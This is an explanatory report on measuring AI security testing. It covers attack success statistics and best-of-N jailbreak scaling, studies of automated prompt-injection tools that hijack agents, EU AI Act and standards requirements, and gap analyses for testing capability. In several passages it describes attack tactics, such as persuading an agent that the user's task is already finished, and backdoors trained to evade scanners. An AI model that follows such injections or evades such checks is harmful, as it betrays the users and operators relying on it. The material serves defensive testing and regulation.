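When every attempt fails, a tester can still calculate an upper confidence limit on the success rate. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 - p)^n. The 95% limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, roughly 3/n. If all 300 attempts fail, for example, the true success rate could still be about 1%.

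An attacker who makes N independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 - (1 - p)^N

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester could run 300 attacks on such a system without success and release it, even though an attacker would probably break it within 100 attempts.

| True success rate per attempt | Attacker succeeds within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries | Failed attempts a tester needs to rule out this rate |
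|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester needs to make about 58 attempts, all unsuccessful, for every attempt the attacker can make. If the attacker has 100 tries, the tester needs about 5,840. If the operator blocks the attacker after ten tries, the tester needs about 584. Limiting attempts therefore reduces the amount of testing needed and makes the system harder to attack.

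A few successes raise the limit. If five of 1,000 attempts succeed, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the 95% limit is about 1%.

These calculations depend heavily on the tests being independent. Three hundred rewordings of one attack may all fail for the same reason, in which case the tester learns little more than from the first. The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an adaptive attacker may do much better.

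### How success grows with repeated attempts

Tests of language models and agents clearly show that repeating attacks raises their success rate. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* covers tests in which government staff repeated their attacks on an AI agent. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

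An average success rate isn't enough to predict how many requests will succeed over repeated attempts. Suppose a tester tries 100 forbidden requests on a chatbot and 1% of all attempts succeed. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, about 63 of them will succeed at least once in 100 tries each. But if one request always works and the other 99 never do, only that one will succeed, however many tries are made.

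Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation between requests to predict the effect of a larger budget. They make n attempts at each request, count the successes, and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the requests' success rates. One of the curve's two parameters, α (alpha), determines how fast the share of requests that resist every attempt shrinks:

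success after N tries = 1 - (1 - success after n tries) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 tries and α is 0.4. Increasing the budget to 1,000 tries multiplies the remaining 40% by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, which leaves 16%. The predicted success rate is therefore 84%.

With 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (Elsewhere in the paper, the error is 1.25 points.) The prediction applies only to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from failures. Because a beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, the predicted rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. That would be wrong for an action that the surrounding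 software blocks completely.

The number of tries can change which attack looks better. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method called ADV-LLM succeeded more often than simple random changes to the text when each had one try, but less often when each had 15.

Some attackers get only one chance and need an attack that works every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five. A report that gives a success rate "over five attempts" has to state whether it counts at least one success or requires all five.

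### Success rates that can't be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how easily a comparison can go wrong. In an earlier study, a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, while GCG, the token-swapping attack, succeeded on 31%. The study concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

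Generation Exploitation got 392 responses to each request, using 49 settings for choosing the next word, and counted only the most harmful one. GCG got a single response to its final prompt. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests from another study to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its word choice set very high. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the other study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% and most of the others below 60% on Llama 2. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a new jailbreak should beat plain repetition before anyone calls it effective.

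The attack success rate also depends on which requests are tested. Those 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A chatbot that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without doing anything dangerous.

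Judge errors can also create a difference where none exists. In one of the paper's examples, attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it misses more successes on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

Even two runs of the same tool can give very different results. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports 28 automated test runs on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) could change the outcome by a factor of eight. A company that runs a tool once before an update and once after it could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

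Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what counts as success, which goals they are sampling, and what resources and information the attacker has. Two success rates are comparable only if these definitions match and the tests measure both rates accurately.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack?

Developers often collect successful attacks and retrain the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger collection can be worse than a smaller one.

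PISmith and RL-Hammer are automated tools that train a language model to write prompt injections. In a test on 560 practice tasks with an agent based on Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked the agent on 385 tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 187 tasks and 4,282 injections for RL-Hammer.

He and colleagues retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 different tasks. They used one fixed attack and two search programs that could make about 250 tries per task. None of these three attacks had supplied the training examples. The most successful one hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection on 47.5% of the tasks and the other copy on 27.5%.

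They repeated the experiment with a second model and a second training method. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on the attacks and gets a reward for finishing the user's task safely, while in imitation training it copies recorded safe behaviour. They also tested their own tool, PIPETTE, which gives its attacking model an extra reward for using a new strategy. The table shows the highest hijacking rate among the three attacks.

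| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection was larger than RL-Hammer's for both models but gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons. Its size didn't cause this, because PIPETTE had the largest collection for both models (8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B) and the best results throughout.

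He et al. think the difference is partly due to variety. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more reward by reusing that trick than by looking for another. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

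To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked, then reduced the descriptions to 32 basic strategies. They scored how well each tool's strategies explained a set of unseen attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving early in its run, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

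The evidence is only suggestive. The main result is 19 hijackings against 11 on 40 tasks. If the two sets of results were independent samples, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The other three differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer are one or two tasks each.

The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against the original Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in general. The search programs used a small attacking model, and a stronger one might do better. Nobody has checked the strategy scores against human judgement. He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

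### Knowing when a search has run dry

Testers can sort successful attacks by how they work and keep testing until new kinds stop appearing. A standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of successful attacks. If 200 successful attacks fall into 14 kinds, and six of those kinds have appeared only once, the chance is about 6/200, or 3%.

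This estimate applies only to further attacks from the same source. RL-Hammer stopped improving at a score of 0.20 on a model where PIPETTE reached 0.60, so a tool can stop making progress well before it has found all of a model's weaknesses. Testers therefore need more than one source of attacks, ideally including people. *Large Empirical Case Study* found in the tests on GPT-4o-mini that several testing agents together produced more types of attack, while single agents were better at exploring variations of one type.

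### What a stopping rule should state

A tester can defend a decision to stop by writing down in advance what the testing has to show. For the company assistant that reads employees' email, the rule might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider who can send email to an employee, but can't see the assistant's replies, tries to get it to send out an internal file |
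| Attacker's budget | 100 emails before an alarm blocks the sender |
| Variety of attacks | Two unrelated search programs and a team of people, all with a description of the defences, continuing until the chance of a new kind of success is below 3% |
| Confidence limit | No success in 5,840 further attempts, drawn from all three sources, on the final version |
| Retest triggers | Any change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or filters, or a newly published attack that might work |

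The number of test attempts needed depends on the possible damage and the cost of testing. A company might accept far fewer attempts for an assistant that can only read a public calendar than for one that can make payments. Lempinen and colleagues therefore let users of their testing tool choose the number of repetitions.

The tester has to set the number of attempts before starting. Suppose that each time an attack succeeds, a team patches only that attack and restarts its count at zero. If the true success rate stays at 1%, the team has about a 5% chance of seeing 300 failed attacks in a row on any one count, but a 63% chance of seeing this at least once in 20 counts. It could then report 300 failed attacks in a row for a system that is no safer than before.

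When an attack succeeds, the developer should therefore look for the underlying weakness. After the repair, the search for new kinds of attack has to start again, because an attack that failed against the old version may work against the new one.

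## What do laws and standards require a security test to show?

The cybersecurity rule in the EU's AI Act, Article 15(5), requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) needs measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The Act does not specify how many attacks testers should try or what success rate is too high.

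Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before release to check that it meets the Act's requirements, including the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5), which doesn't itself mention testing. Before testing, they must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers therefore need a pass mark but choose it themselves, and for most stand-alone systems they also carry out the assessment.

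### Which systems, and from when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

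A bank's model for approving personal loans is a stand-alone high-risk system, but the bank's fraud detector is not, because the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. A hospital's model for choosing HIV drugs may count as a medical device, in which case the 2028 date applies. An antivirus scanner or an assistant that reads employees' email would usually not be high-risk.

Systems already on the market on the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A loan model released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15(5) for years, even though attackers would keep finding new ways to fool it.

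Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for these models. It refers providers to a code of practice instead.

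### The draft standard behind Article 15(5)

Harmonised standards are supposed to provide most of the technical detail for high-risk systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them, and the European Commission reviews each one. If a standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The law then presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Providers may comply in another way, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves.

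The standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, a CEN-CENELEC draft of May 2026. Clause 11 of the draft covers these kinds of test:

- poisoning-resistance testing
- adversarial testing, with separate parts on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know
- confidentiality testing
- testing for exploitation of the model or algorithm
- composite and red-team testing (red teaming is open-ended attack by people or programs playing the adversary)

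Clause 11 also covers acceptance criteria and which events in a system's life call for testing. The draft's stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. But the acceptance criteria fill less than a page, which leaves little room for a pass mark for each kind of model and attack.

The draft's definitions could affect what providers test. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change, so padded malware might not count. Its definition of model evasion is wider, covering any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider who read only the first definition could run AutoAttack, pass, and never test padded malware.

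The draft defines other attacks more broadly than usual. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a system retrieves while running, and its definition of confidentiality attacks includes extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection. It does not cover conventional security, so a provider would probably need other standards for testing file loaders, passwords and access to a document index.

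It is less clear whether these requirements cover jailbreaks. Both Article 15(5) and the draft's introduction refer to unauthorised third parties, but the person jailbreaking a chatbot is often a customer with a valid account. However, the draft also tells providers to take foreseeable misuse into account, which may be enough to cover jailbreaks.

One of the draft's principles is that security techniques "cannot be equally mature or available for all AI system types and contexts". If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This is realistic, since a bank could reasonably explain that it had checked a model's origin instead of searching for every possible backdoor trigger. But a provider could also describe an expensive test as unattainable, and someone with enough expertise would have to read the documentation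 to notice.

The next principle is that no system can be free of all cybersecurity risk and that the standard doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. So although following the standard would give a provider a legal presumption of compliance, it wouldn't show that the system is secure.

### After the enquiry

The enquiry on prEN 18282, the stage when national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on a draft, opened on 7 May 2026. The German consultation on the CEN-CENELEC text closed on 15 July. On 21 October, the European Parliament still described all but one of the AI Act standards as under development. The CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry from early summer forecast publication on 12 January 2027.

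The May text may change very little before then. Drafts normally go to a formal vote after the enquiry, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards, after the drafters had missed deadlines in April and August. Under these measures, a draft skips the vote if the enquiry's outcome is positive, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next version. The first edition might therefore keep acceptance criteria that a tester objected to in June 2026.

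The standards bodies say that these measures are temporary and that the enquiry remains open to everyone with an interest. But in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how these standards are made.

EN 18286, the one finished standard, gives some idea of how long it takes for a published standard to be referenced in the Official Journal. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed it as published in July, but the reference came only in the autumn. If prEN 18282 comes out in January and its reference also takes about three months, providers of stand-alone systems will have less than eight months to use it before the rules apply. EN 18286 won't help them with Article 15(5) because it covers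 quality management under Article 17 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026).

### ETSI's baseline

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is finished and covers AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Following it is voluntary and doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

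The ninth of the standard's 13 principles covers testing. As part of a security assessment, developers must test every model, application and system they release, and organisations must test these systems again before deploying them. But the standard doesn't name a test method or set a pass mark, so a developer who ran one old collection of attacks, recorded the result and released the model could claim to have met the testing requirement.

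Many of the provisions that would make testing more demanding are only recommendations, which ETSI's documents mark with "should" instead of "shall". Developers and operators should use independent testers with relevant skills. Developers should also share their findings with operators, test again after a major update, and check that a model's outputs don't let users reconstruct training data or gain unintended influence over the system. The provision on outputs covers ordinary users, so it fits jailbreaks better than the wording about unauthorised third parties does.

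A separate specification, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to check whether a system conforms to EN 304 223. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. TS 104 216 will largely determine how strict the baseline is in practice, since assessors could easily disagree about what counts as testing "as part of a security assessment process". The British government planned to align its voluntary code of practice with the ETSI standard.

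### International and American guidance

ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It contains recommendations rather than requirements, but the European CEN-CENELEC draft adapts its definition of data poisoning from an earlier version of 27090.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series is specifically about testing. Part 2 dates from 2025, and a part on red teaming is planned. Portail Qualité still listed the series as under development in July 2026.

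OWASP published an AI Testing Guide, separate from its AI Exchange, in November 2025. It is closer to a working manual than the other documents here. It groups tests by target (application, model, infrastructure or data) and describes what to try and what result to expect for each test. A company can write the guide into a contract, but no law requires anyone to use it.

In the United States, the standards institute NIST publishes the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which testers can use to see which kinds of attack a plan has left out. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST calls on organisations to evaluate and document the security of their AI systems. Both documents are voluntary, and under the framework each organisation decides how much risk it will accept.

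| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Binding force | Tests named | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15(5) | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Law, for high-risk systems | None by name | The provider sets one in advance |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Law, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing | None |
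| prEN 18282 | Draft, with publication forecast for January 2027 | Voluntary, but would give a presumption of compliance once in the Official Journal | Poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality, exploitation, composite and red-team | A short set of acceptance criteria |
| EN 304 223 | Published December 2025; TS 104 216 in development as of January 2026 | Voluntary | None by name | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Mainly describes threats and countermeasures | None |
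| ISO/IEC 42119 | Part 2 published in 2025; series in development as of July 2026 | Voluntary | Tests of data and models, with red teaming planned | Left to the test plan |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Published November 2025 | Voluntary | Tests of the application, model, infrastructure and data | An expected result for each test |
| NIST taxonomy and risk framework | Published 2025 and 2023 | Voluntary | The taxonomy classifies attacks | None |

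### Should standards set fixed thresholds?

Product standards often set numerical requirements. For example, a common type of fire door has to hold back a fire for 30 minutes, and a laboratory can test this by putting the door in a furnace and timing it. An equivalent rule for AI might allow no more than 1% of prompt injections to succeed.

A fixed numerical threshold would make it harder for providers to set themselves an easy test. Under Article 9, a provider can choose a threshold that its system already meets and an attack too weak to threaten it. Weak tests made most of the 12 language-model defences described earlier look much more effective than they were, even though their developers were publishing for other researchers to check. A company assessing its own product has more reason to choose an easy test. Without a common threshold, a buyer can't compare two products by their test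 reports, and a regulator has to argue about what was "appropriate".

The EU's legislators accepted part of this argument when they required providers to set thresholds before testing, but they let providers choose the values. Chouldechova and colleagues support another part by arguing for shared definitions, though they don't call for legal limits.

Standards bodies have mostly avoided setting a single pass mark. ETSI lets operators choose controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk, and NIST also leaves risk tolerance to each organisation. The principles in the CEN-CENELEC draft suggest a similar approach, because techniques are more mature for some kinds of system than for others.

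Results for language models show how a numerical limit on successful attacks could mislead. If a standard had allowed at most 5% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to succeed, GPT-5 Mini would have passed without any defence, even though adaptive attacks usually succeed against it. A lower limit wouldn't have helped, because the measured success rate was already zero.

Standards also take a long time to write. The Commission requested the AI Act standards in May 2023, and the cybersecurity standard is due more than three and a half years later. AgentDojo was created after that request, and its original attacks are already dated. ETSI's December 2025 standard cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although NIST had already published a newer one.

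These objections are strong for tests against attacks that keep improving, but weaker for other tests. A standard could reasonably require that a document index leak no restricted files. It could also fail any model whose audit disproves the developer's differential-privacy guarantee, and require a proof that small control systems meet their written safety requirements.

For language models and agents, it would make more sense to standardise the test procedure. A standard could require testers to give the attacker a description of the defence, allow a stated number of attempts, and report an upper confidence limit as well as the measured rate. The provider would still choose the threshold, but could no longer meet it simply by choosing a weak attack. Testers could adopt new attacks without waiting for a new edition of the standard. It is therefore sensible that these systems have no universal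 threshold, but it is a defect that EN 304 223 doesn't require any minimum test procedure.

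## How is a gap analysis of testing capability carried out?

A provider that sets its own pass mark still needs testers who can run the tests, and it can use a gap analysis to check whether it has them. The provider compares the tests it needs with the tests it can carry out, then lists and ranks what is missing. The result fits in a spreadsheet with one row per threat. The hard part is deciding what counts as being able to test for a threat.

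### The steps

1. Fix the scope. The analysts decide which component to look at, which attackers to worry about and whose capability to measure. Researchers have trained thousands of comparison models to study membership inference, which a hospital with two testers can't do, so the same row can be full for the research field and empty for the hospital.
2. Choose a list of needs, such as a catalogue of attacks or the tests in a standard.
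3. List the available methods and tools, with each tool's version, the access it requires and who knows how to use it.
4. Match the two lists in both directions. Asking which tools serve each need can give a different answer from asking which needs each tool serves.
5. Grade each match by the evidence that the test works.
6. Rank the gaps by the risk they leave and the effort of closing them.
7. Set a date for repeating the analysis.

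Analysts can only find gaps in the needs they have listed. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists numbered attack techniques, such as prompt injection (AML.T0051), while a standard lists what a provider has to show. A bank could have a test for every requirement in a standard and still have none for some technique in ATLAS, so analysts should check their main list against a second one.

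Grading stops analysts from treating a vendor's brochure and a measured result as the same thing. Four grades are enough for most purposes:

| Grade | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| None | The organisation has no method it could run |
| Claimed | A developer, vendor or standard says that a tool covers the threat |
| Demonstrated | Someone has measured how well the tool finds known or planted weaknesses in a similar component |
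| Adaptive | The tool has also worked against an opponent who adapted to it, or has itself adapted to a defence and beaten it |

A scanner gets the top grade if it finds threats designed to evade it. Khilar's method for reading backdoor triggers from a model's weights worked on ordinary backdoors but failed on those trained to evade it, so its grade is only "demonstrated". An attack tool gets the top grade if it breaks defences that fixed attacks couldn't, as the search programs of Nasr and colleagues did.

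### ETSI's techniques against the draft European standard

Analysts can use the same method to compare two documents. CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the draft standard for Article 15(5) of the AI Act, names five types of test in clause 11. A provider might look to ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) for techniques to carry out these tests.

| Test type in the draft standard | What ETSI's report offers | Grade |
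|---|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance | No technique | None |
| Adversarial | 20 attack techniques | Demonstrated, mostly on images; adaptive in a few cases |
| Confidentiality | No technique for measuring leaks | None |
| Exploitation of the model or algorithm | Fuzzing and comparison with other models, which can expose some flaws | Demonstrated for a few kinds of flaw |
| Composite and red-team | No technique, and integration testing is out of scope | None |

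All 20 attack techniques in ETSI's overview produce adversarial examples. Twelve need full knowledge of the model and eight need none. ETSI rates them for computation required, number of queries and quality of the resulting examples, which would help a provider choose relevant attacks, as the draft requires. The overview has no section on attackers with partial knowledge.

The grade in the adversarial row is justified. Some of the techniques even come from work on defeating a particular defence. Carlini and Wagner, for example, designed their attack to show that defensive distillation didn't work. But ETSI doesn't explain how to adapt an attack to a new defence, so a provider that only ran all 20 techniques would be running a fixed test.

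ETSI describes no tests that would fill the empty rows. Its introduction says that security testing should extend to the training data, but the document gives no technique for doing so. The word "poisoning" appears only in the title of a cited paper, and "confidentiality" only in a list of security properties. The closest thing to a confidentiality test is the surrogate model, but ETSI uses it only to produce adversarial examples and doesn't measure how good a copy it is.

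This is mostly a gap in one document, because testers can already plant poison in a copy of the training data, run LiRA or plant canaries. ETSI could fill much of the table by describing these methods. But nobody has a method for finding every kind of unknown backdoor trigger. An analyst should record which kind of gap each row has, since buying a tool or training someone to use it only helps if a method exists.

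The list of needs is weak on agents. None of the draft's five test types is specific to language models or agents, although the draft defines prompt injection. Its clause on protective measures has separate parts on prevention, detection and response for each of poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks, but covers threats to generative models together in less than a page. ETSI's report doesn't deal with prompt injection or agents. A comparison of the two documents would therefore have no row for an agent that follows instructions in a planted email, unless the analyst added one from another source.

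ETSI had planned to avoid this kind of imbalance. In a note to the Internet Engineering Task Force, ETSI (2019) announced that its work on security testing would start with "a state-of-the-art and gap analysis" of what was possible and where the limits lay. The work was also supposed to draw its threats from ETSI's AI Threat Ontology and to cover five topics. The report published in July 2024 has no section on gap analysis, doesn't cite the ontology, and omits two of the five topics: test data from a security point of view and test goals for security attributes. ETSI may have done the gap analysis without publishing it. But starting from a list of threats, and keeping a row for each, would have made poisoning hard to overlook.

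### Scoring a support agent

Suppose a company sells boilers online and uses an agent to answer customers. The agent reads their emails, looks up their orders, keeps notes on each customer and can pay refunds of up to €200. The company has two testers.

They start the list of needs with the threats that the OWASP AI Exchange names for agents, which include goal hijacking, unauthorised use of tools, poisoning of long-term memory and abuse of delegated authority. They drop the threats that involve several agents, because their agent works alone, and add some that concern the model and the customer records.

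| Threat | Best test the team can run | Grade now | Grade needed | Risk (1-5) | Days to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged commands to the refund tool | None | None | Demonstrated | 5 | 2 |
| Instructions hidden in a customer's email | 200 fixed attacks | Demonstrated | Adaptive | 5 | 15 |
| Planted instructions that stay in the agent's notes | A scanner whose maker lists this threat | Claimed | Adaptive | 4 | 8 |
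| One customer seeing another's orders | Two test accounts and a planted order | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | 4 | 0 |
| Customer records leaking from the fine-tuned model | None | None | Demonstrated | 3 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks in Polish | None | None | Demonstrated | 2 | 2 |
| Backdoor in the downloaded model | A scanner that finds some triggers | Demonstrated for those triggers | Adaptive | 4 | No known method |

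The company doesn't need the top grade everywhere. Software with fixed rules decides who may see an order, so a test with two accounts is enough. The agent's response to an email depends on the wording, and attackers can keep rewording their emails, so the company needs a test that also keeps trying new wordings.

OWASP AI Exchange suggests judging how severe an agent's failure is by how much the agent can do on its own and whether the effect lasts across sessions, can spread to other agents, and can be undone. Planted notes score 4 here because they could influence every later conversation with that customer.

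A team can rank the gaps by dividing each one's risk by the days of work needed to close it, but this can put a minor risk ahead of a serious one because it takes less work. Forged commands come first, with 2.5 points a day, followed by jailbreaks in Polish, with 1 point, and then the planted notes. Hidden instructions in emails, one of the two worst risks, come fourth, with 0.33 points. The company could instead require its testers to close every gap with a risk of 5 before release, and use the ratio only for the others.

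More testing won't close the backdoor gap, but the company can reduce the risk by choosing a model with good provenance records and by enforcing the €200 limit in the refund software, so that a triggered model can't exceed it. It should also record that it accepts the remaining risk. It could reasonably repeat the analysis after three months, or sooner if the agent gets a new tool.

### Analyses that compare descriptions

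Many published gap analyses compare one description with another, without running anything. This method is quick and can be broad in scope, but it can't support a grade higher than "claimed" unless the analysts also look up test results.

ETSI (2025) compared the AI Act with its own work programme in TR 104 065 to find gaps and ways to fill them. The word "shall" appears 888 times in the Act, but most of those duties fall on governments and EU bodies, so ETSI narrowed the list to the ones that concern standards. It then went through the Act article by article and listed the relevant ETSI documents in a table. A second table lists the articles that each document serves.

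The two tables are inconsistent about testing. The second lists ETSI's report on security testing as applying to "All" of the Act. In the first, the row for Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, doesn't mention that report. It describes metrics as a topic of growing interest and points to a document on transparency. A reader could conclude either that ETSI's testing report applies to the whole Act or that it doesn't apply to the article where it would matter most.

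ETSI warns that the mapping is indicative, may have missed some standards, and doesn't mean that following a listed document ensures compliance. The analysis also counts activity, and its conclusion is that ETSI is active in all 12 areas of AI work it identified. However, a committee can be active in an area for years without producing a test that anyone can run.

In *BLACKICE*, Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald (2025) of the software company Databricks packaged 14 open-source tools so that testers can install them together. To compare the tools with attacks, they mapped the toolkit's capabilities to ATLAS and to Databricks' own security framework. The mapping has six rows: direct prompt injection and jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, data leakage from language models, hallucinations, adversarial examples, and unsafe model files.

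They describe the coverage as comprehensive, but the table has no row for poisoned training data, membership inference or model extraction, so a hospital worried about its patients' records would learn little from it. One of the 14 tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, includes attacks for membership inference and model extraction. An analyst would discover this omission from the table only by starting from the tools.

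Coverage can also be weak in a row that lists a tool. For unsafe model files, the toolkit has Fickling, which flagged nearly every harmless file in the comparison by Qin and colleagues. The number of tools is also a poor measure of coverage, because one of the 14 mainly runs academic tests of skills such as reading and mathematics, and another edits what a model knows.

Most gap analyses leave out software conflicts between testing tools. Older tools for attacking classifiers need software that conflicts with newer tools for language models, so a team could have both on its list and still be unable to run them on the same machine without extra work. Kaplan and colleagues solve this problem with a package that keeps the conflicting tools apart.

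### Analyses that run the tools

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran the scanners Garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval. Each scanner sends attacks to a language model and uses an evaluator, the scanner's test oracle, to decide which attacks succeeded. The researchers sent about 5,000 prompts in total to four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. They then labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand to measure how often the evaluators were right.

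Garak had the widest range of attacks and the highest success rates, from about 20% for prompts that exploit social biases to nearly 70% for prompts that ask for insecure code. But its evaluator, which mostly searches responses for particular words or patterns, also made the most mistakes, with an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT, which uses a language model as its evaluator, was the most reliable. A comparison based only on features would have put Garak first, because it would not have included evaluator errors.

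A company could therefore have good attacks and a poor way of judging them, and a single grade for "jailbreak testing" would hide this. Grading the attacks and the evaluator separately, then giving the row the lower grade, would make more sense. Brokman and colleagues also had to group about 35 kinds of attack into five categories to compare the scanners. Broad rows make comparison easier, but a tool can be counted as covering a row when it has only one of the attacks in it.

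These results describe software from the second half of 2024. Lempinen and colleagues published a table of six tools and their limitations in April 2026. According to the table, Garak relies heavily on fixed attacks and has a high margin of error, while PyRIT takes a lot of skill in writing prompts and lacks formal reports. Both descriptions appear to come from the 2024 comparison, so the table probably repeats its findings rather than independently confirming them. Either tool may have improved since 2024.

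Some of the skill scanners that Mecca and colleagues compared also raised alarms for the wrong reasons. In both cases, researchers found the weakness only by running the tools on examples with known answers.

### Analyses of the whole field

Literature reviews look for gaps in what researchers have studied. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, followed PRISMA guidelines for finding and selecting studies. Standard image collections, such as handwritten digits, came up often in the papers they selected, but benchmarks for red teaming were rare. They also note that most testing is in English, and describe a Chinese benchmark that exposed weaknesses English ones had missed. Analysts who used only the main headings of ATLAS or the draft standard would miss this gap, because language isn't one of those headings.

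A count of papers is only a rough guide to testing capability. Researchers may keep testing on images of handwritten digits because they are familiar and easy to use, and a company may have a good test that it has never published.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts which gaps to close first. They interviewed senior people in the field, then held a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities for importance. Seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. The researchers combined importance, difficulty and how much work was already under way into a score for cost-effectiveness.

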